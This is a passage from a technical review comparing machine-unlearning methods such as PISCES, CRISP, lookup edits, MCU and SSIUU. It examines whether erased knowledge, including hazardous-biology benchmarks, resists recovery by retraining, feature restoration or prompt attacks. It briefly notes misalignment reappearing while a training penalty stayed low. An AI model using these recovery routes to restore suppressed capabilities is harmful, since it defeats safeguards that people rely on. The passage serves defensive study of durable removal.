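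The Llama results are the best argument for PISCES, because it and RMU looked almost identical before fine-tuning and only the recovery test separated them. Even so, fine-tuning restored about 63% of the accuracy that PISCES had removed in Llama, and about 43% in Gemma. The fine-tuning text did not contain the answers, so much of this knowledge had probably stayed in the model. In Gemma, MEMIT resisted fine-tuning as well as PISCES did, but it had also severely damaged the model's other abilities, which shows that general damage can look like robust removal.

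Some of the surviving knowledge may lie outside the MLP blocks, since attention heads also seem to store facts. Across the eleven concepts in Gemma, erasure worked better when the chosen SAE features matched the concept closely (closeness of match had a correlation of −0.72 with remaining accuracy). It worked well for golf and baseball and less well for uranium, for which the SAE had no precise features.

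Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, train the model to stop activating the features. They first find the features that are active on many more tokens of the target text than of the retain text, then keep those whose total activation is also much higher on the target text. They fine-tune a small set of added weights at several layers to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[a_i^{(t)} + \lambda c_t\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\lVert h^{(t)} - h_0^{(t)} \rVert^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{coherence}}$$

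Here $a_i^{(t)}$ is the activation of a chosen feature at token $t$, $c_t$ is the average activation of all features at that token, and $h$ and $h_0$ are the residual-stream vectors of the trained and original models. The last term keeps the trained model's final layer close to the original's on twenty harmless sentences about the same field. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

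CRISP lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on school and college biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to 34.5% and school and college biology to 67.8%. Including school and college biology makes this a fairer test of side effects than the SAEBench unlearning score, which leaves biology out of the questions the model should still answer correctly. CRISP harmed free writing more than multiple-choice performance. On prompts about harmless and target-related topics, it reduced the Llama model's fluency from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, while RMU reduced it to 0.56.

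Ashuach and colleagues say that some information may persist, and they leave testing resistance to extraction for future work. That test matters because the first term of the loss requires only that the SAE stop detecting certain features. Training could achieve this by discarding the knowledge or by encoding it in directions that the SAE captures poorly, and either could produce a WMDP score near 30%. In BLOCK-EM, misalignment returned while a similar penalty stayed close to zero.

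### Editing where the model looks a fact up

A model recalls a fact in several steps. When a prompt contains an athlete's name, some MLP layers add information about the athlete's sport to the residual stream at the position of the name. Later components move that information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that most methods for locating a fact pick out the later components, because those have the most direct effect on the output. An edit there leaves the fact in the residual stream, where a differently worded question could still retrieve it. They propose editing only the MLP layers that look the fact up.

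To find those layers, the researchers trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. This doesn't work for CounterFact, a dataset of miscellaneous facts whose answers don't fall into a few categories. Instead, they first identified the components that directly change the answer, then the MLP blocks that supply those components with the most useful information.

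They then fine-tuned only the chosen layers so that the model would give a false answer for each target fact, correct answers for other facts, and normal predictions on ordinary text. For comparison, they made the same edits to components chosen for their effect on the output, to randomly chosen components, and to the whole model. They averaged the results over Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

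The lookup edits carried over best to a new question format. The researchers trained the models on sentences of the form "plays the sport of", then tested them with multiple-choice questions. When they had edited 16 or 64 individual athletes, the models with lookup edits gave the new answer more often than any others, by a margin of more than 40%. The lookup edits also did better on multiple-choice and reworded questions from CounterFact, and accidentally changed slightly fewer similar facts.

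Guo and colleagues tested relearning with Deeb and Roger's design, retraining the model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. Retraining recovered about 20% of the forgotten information after lookup edits and up to 63% after edits to components chosen by their effect on the output. Probe results were consistent with this. The early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after the output-based edits, but represented it less after the lookup edits than after any other method.

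An earlier finding was that locating a fact does little to help edit it. These results suggest that it does help when the method finds where the fact enters the computation. But the relearning evidence comes from a single task. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, retraining on half the players revealed the answer for the rest, and on CounterFact retraining recovered almost nothing whichever components they had edited. The main experiments also replaced facts rather than just removing them. If the 20% is an accuracy, it is below the roughly one third that a model without the facts would get by guessing among three sports, so the edited models were probably still giving many of the false answers. That would show that the replacements held, but not that every trace of the original facts was gone.

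Editing MLP blocks without singling out the lookup layers is much less robust. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tested a method called MLP Breaking, which pushes MLP outputs on the forget text away from their original directions. The method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 27.3%, but retraining on other questions brought accuracy on the held-out ones back to 55.8%.

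### Directions that retraining restores slowly

The same paper suggests why such edits come undone. Activations vary much more along a few dominant directions than along the rest, and ordinary unlearning mostly changes those few. Retraining then reverses the changes, often by more than 90%, because the dominant directions are common to many examples and training on some of the forgotten material affects them all. Under a simplified model of training, the fraction restored along direction $k$ after $T$ steps is about

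$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a constant. With $cT = 1$, a direction with variance 4 recovers by 98%, and one with variance 0.1 by less than 10%.

The proposed remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to act on the remaining directions. The researchers combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of each weight update. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, retrained and tested on separate groups of questions.

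| Method | Cybersecurity: unlearned | Cybersecurity: retrained | Biology: unlearned | Biology: retrained | MMLU (biology runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

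This is some of the best evidence that a removal can last. After retraining, the last method's biology score is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its MMLU score has hardly changed, so general damage can't explain the result, although it could for MEMIT in Gemma. CIR accounts for most of the improvement and MCU for the rest. Adding MCU also reduced recovery in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

Like other tests that use Deeb and Roger's design, this one would miss knowledge that the edit had hidden separately for each fact. The paper also leaves jailbreaks and recovery through lower-precision weights for later work. These methods act on directions of high or low variance, not on SAE features. If the analysis is right, feature edits may be easy to reverse, because the SAE training objective favours large directions, which retraining restores fastest.

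### Erasing an answer or outweighing it

A model can stop giving an answer because the neurons that supported it have weakened or because others now oppose it. *Erase or Hide?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, measures which of these happens. A neuron's influence on an answer is its activation $h$ multiplied by the gradient of the answer's probability $P$:

$$A = h \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial h}$$

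If some neurons contribute +5 to an answer's score, erasing the answer would reduce that contribution to 0, while hiding it would leave the +5 in place and add −5 elsewhere. Anything that later disrupted the −5 would bring the answer back. In a Llama model with three billion parameters, most of the common unlearning methods increased negative influence more than they reduced positive influence. The added negative influence arose mainly in the parts of the attention heads that determine which tokens they attend to, so it seems to work by cutting connections between tokens.

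The paper's own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference. The penalty discourages changes, from one training step to the next, in the influence of neurons that count against the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}^-} \sum_{(x,y)} \big\lVert A_i^{\,t-1} - A_i^{\,t} \big\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathcal{I}^-$ contains the neurons with negative influence at step $t$. Since training cannot easily add opposition, it has to reduce support.

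To test recovery, the researchers used three-option questions about celebrities and counted only those the unlearned model got wrong, so every method started at 0% accuracy. They then retrained the Llama model on part of the forget set, or on general instructions unrelated to it, and tested the remaining questions.

| Method | After 10% of forget set | After 30% of forget set | After unrelated instructions |
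|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

NPO trains a model to treat the forgotten answers as dispreferred. The scores are harder to interpret because the questions were selected for wrong answers. A model that repeated its old guesses would stay at 0%, and one that guessed afresh would reach about 33%. Gradient ascent, RMU and gradient difference scored well above 33%, which shows that they left knowledge behind. Scores below 33% are consistent with removal, but they don't show that SSIUU is clearly better than NPO. SSIUU resisted retraining less well on TOFU's invented authors. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, its score for matching the reference answers rose from 17.8% to 31.8%, while the score for gradient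 difference rose from 19.3% to 45.4%.

In a second, more persuasive measurement, the researchers converted the activations at each layer directly into token scores and checked whether the right answer scored higher than a random wrong one. After gradient difference, it did so only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27, compared with the roughly 50% expected from a model with no information. To be wrong that reliably, the model must still distinguish the right answer from the others. After SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%.

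By this standard, strong negative clamps, such as the one in the three-number example, seem to hide a capability more than erase it. PISCES also sets features to negative values, which might partly explain why the capabilities it targets recover under fine-tuning.

### Restoring features in image classifiers

*Suppression or Deletion* looks for hidden knowledge by putting features back. It tests twelve unlearning methods, each meant to make an image classifier forget one class, such as birds. The classifier is a vision transformer pretrained on a large general image collection and then fine-tuned on ten classes. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) also examines internal representations and notes that simple fine-tuning can bring erased concepts back.

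The researchers chose 20 or 40 SAE features for the forgotten class, depending on the dataset. Ablating these features in the original model cut its accuracy on that class by more than 80 percentage points and changed accuracy on the others by less than one, so they were strong causal handles. For each image, the restoration then moves every chosen feature $j$ in the unlearned model towards its value in the original:

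$$\hat{h}_j = h_j^{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,\big(h_j^{\text{original}} - h_j^{\text{unlearned}}\big)$$

On both datasets, eight of the twelve methods went above 80% accuracy on the forgotten class when the researchers restored features at one of three layers. Several had been at 0% before. Methods that weaken selected weights recovered less, and EU-K, which resets whole layers, stayed at 0% throughout.

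One of the eight was retraining from the general checkpoint on the other nine classes. That model had never learned the bird label from bird pictures, but restoration took it from 0% to as much as 99.6%. The paper concludes that features from the general training survive, which is plausible because that training would have included birds. But a high restoration rate is then poor evidence that an unlearning method failed, because a model fine-tuned without the class also has a high rate.

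The size of $\alpha$ adds to the doubt. The researchers set it to 10, so a feature with a value of 3 in the original model and 1 in the unlearned model ends up at 21, seven times its original strength. The restored values also come from a model that recognises birds. As with the search for an added vector, the experiment might therefore give the unlearned model the ability to recognise birds instead of showing that it kept that ability. Restoring the features of a different class on the same images would help to tell which. The zero for EU-K is also ambiguous. The reset may have deleted the class, or the experiment may have missed it because the new layers no longer respond to the old directions.

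### One feature for each concept

SAEmnesia is designed to prevent the splitting that lets a concept remain in features nobody clamped. Cassano and colleagues worked with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion v1.5 and labelled the SAE's training data with 20 objects and 50 styles. They assigned one feature to each concept and added a loss that is low when that feature is strongly active on examples of the concept. Removing an object then requires changing one feature. An earlier method, SAeUron, trains its SAE without labels and may have to search for a group of features.

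The main measure, unlearning accuracy, is the share of images in which a classifier no longer recognises the removed object. With ordinary prompts, it was 97.6% for SAEmnesia and 83.7% for SAeUron. One attack on the prompts lowered these figures to 57.5% and 34.2%, while a second lowered them only to 97.0% and 79.5%. Concentrating a concept in one feature evidently helps, but under the first attack the classifier still recognised the object in 42.5% of SAEmnesia's images. The attacks changed only the prompts, so the clamp was still on when the object reappeared.

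An edit's side effects depend on what it has to preserve. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) adapted SAEmnesia and SAeUron to remove combinations, such as dogs in a cartoon style, while keeping other cartoons and other dogs. SAEmnesia removed 81% of the targets but scored only 11% for preserving objects. SAeUron removed 63% and scored 17% for preserving styles. Their own method, which trains the SAE to give different concepts different patterns of features, scored above 91% on all four measures. They suggest that one feature per concept is too restrictive when concepts share parts.

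### The price of wider coverage

An edit that covers more features is more likely to block every route to a capability, as the results with BLOCK-EM's larger set of 100 features suggest. But it also affects more of what the model should keep. In SAEmnesia, removing one object left average accuracy on everything else at about 90%. Removing nine objects, one after another, left it at 60.9%, compared with 48.4% for SAeUron. Nine objects are a small fraction of what an image generator can draw, and hazardous biology probably involves many more than nine concepts.

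PISCES shows a similar pattern in language models. Across its eleven concepts, Gemma's MMLU score tended to be lower when Gur-Arieh and colleagues edited more features (a correlation of −0.64). They attribute this to accumulated reconstruction error, which better SAEs would reduce. But broad concepts may both need more features and overlap more with general knowledge, and the damage from that overlap would remain even with a better SAE. Larger dictionaries made edits more selective in only some models, and even LEACE harmed a neighbouring attribute when it shared a direction with the erased one.

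The damage from editing more layers is harder to isolate. CRISP trains against features at several layers at once and PISCES edits MLP blocks throughout the model, so their main results don't show what each layer adds. Both kept MMLU scores within 4% of their original level in the main experiments on language models, which shows that editing several layers doesn't necessarily ruin a model. CRISP's loss of fluency shows that multiple-choice tests can miss part of the damage.

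Reported side effects also depend on the strength of each edit. Cassano and colleagues found that SAeUron kept 86% accuracy on other objects and 74% on styles when it removed an object. Kim and colleagues reported about 95% for both, with a lower rate of removal. Comparing two methods at one setting each may therefore show only that one made a stronger edit. Ashuach and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting 200 settings per method. On WMDP-Bio, they found that CRISP kept more ordinary biology knowledge than RMU at similar levels of unlearning.

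All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. The largest language model tested, Gemma-2-9B, has nine billion parameters. Guo and colleagues used it for lookup edits, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* used it for MCU. PISCES and CRISP were tested on models with up to eight billion parameters, and SSIUU on models with up to three billion.
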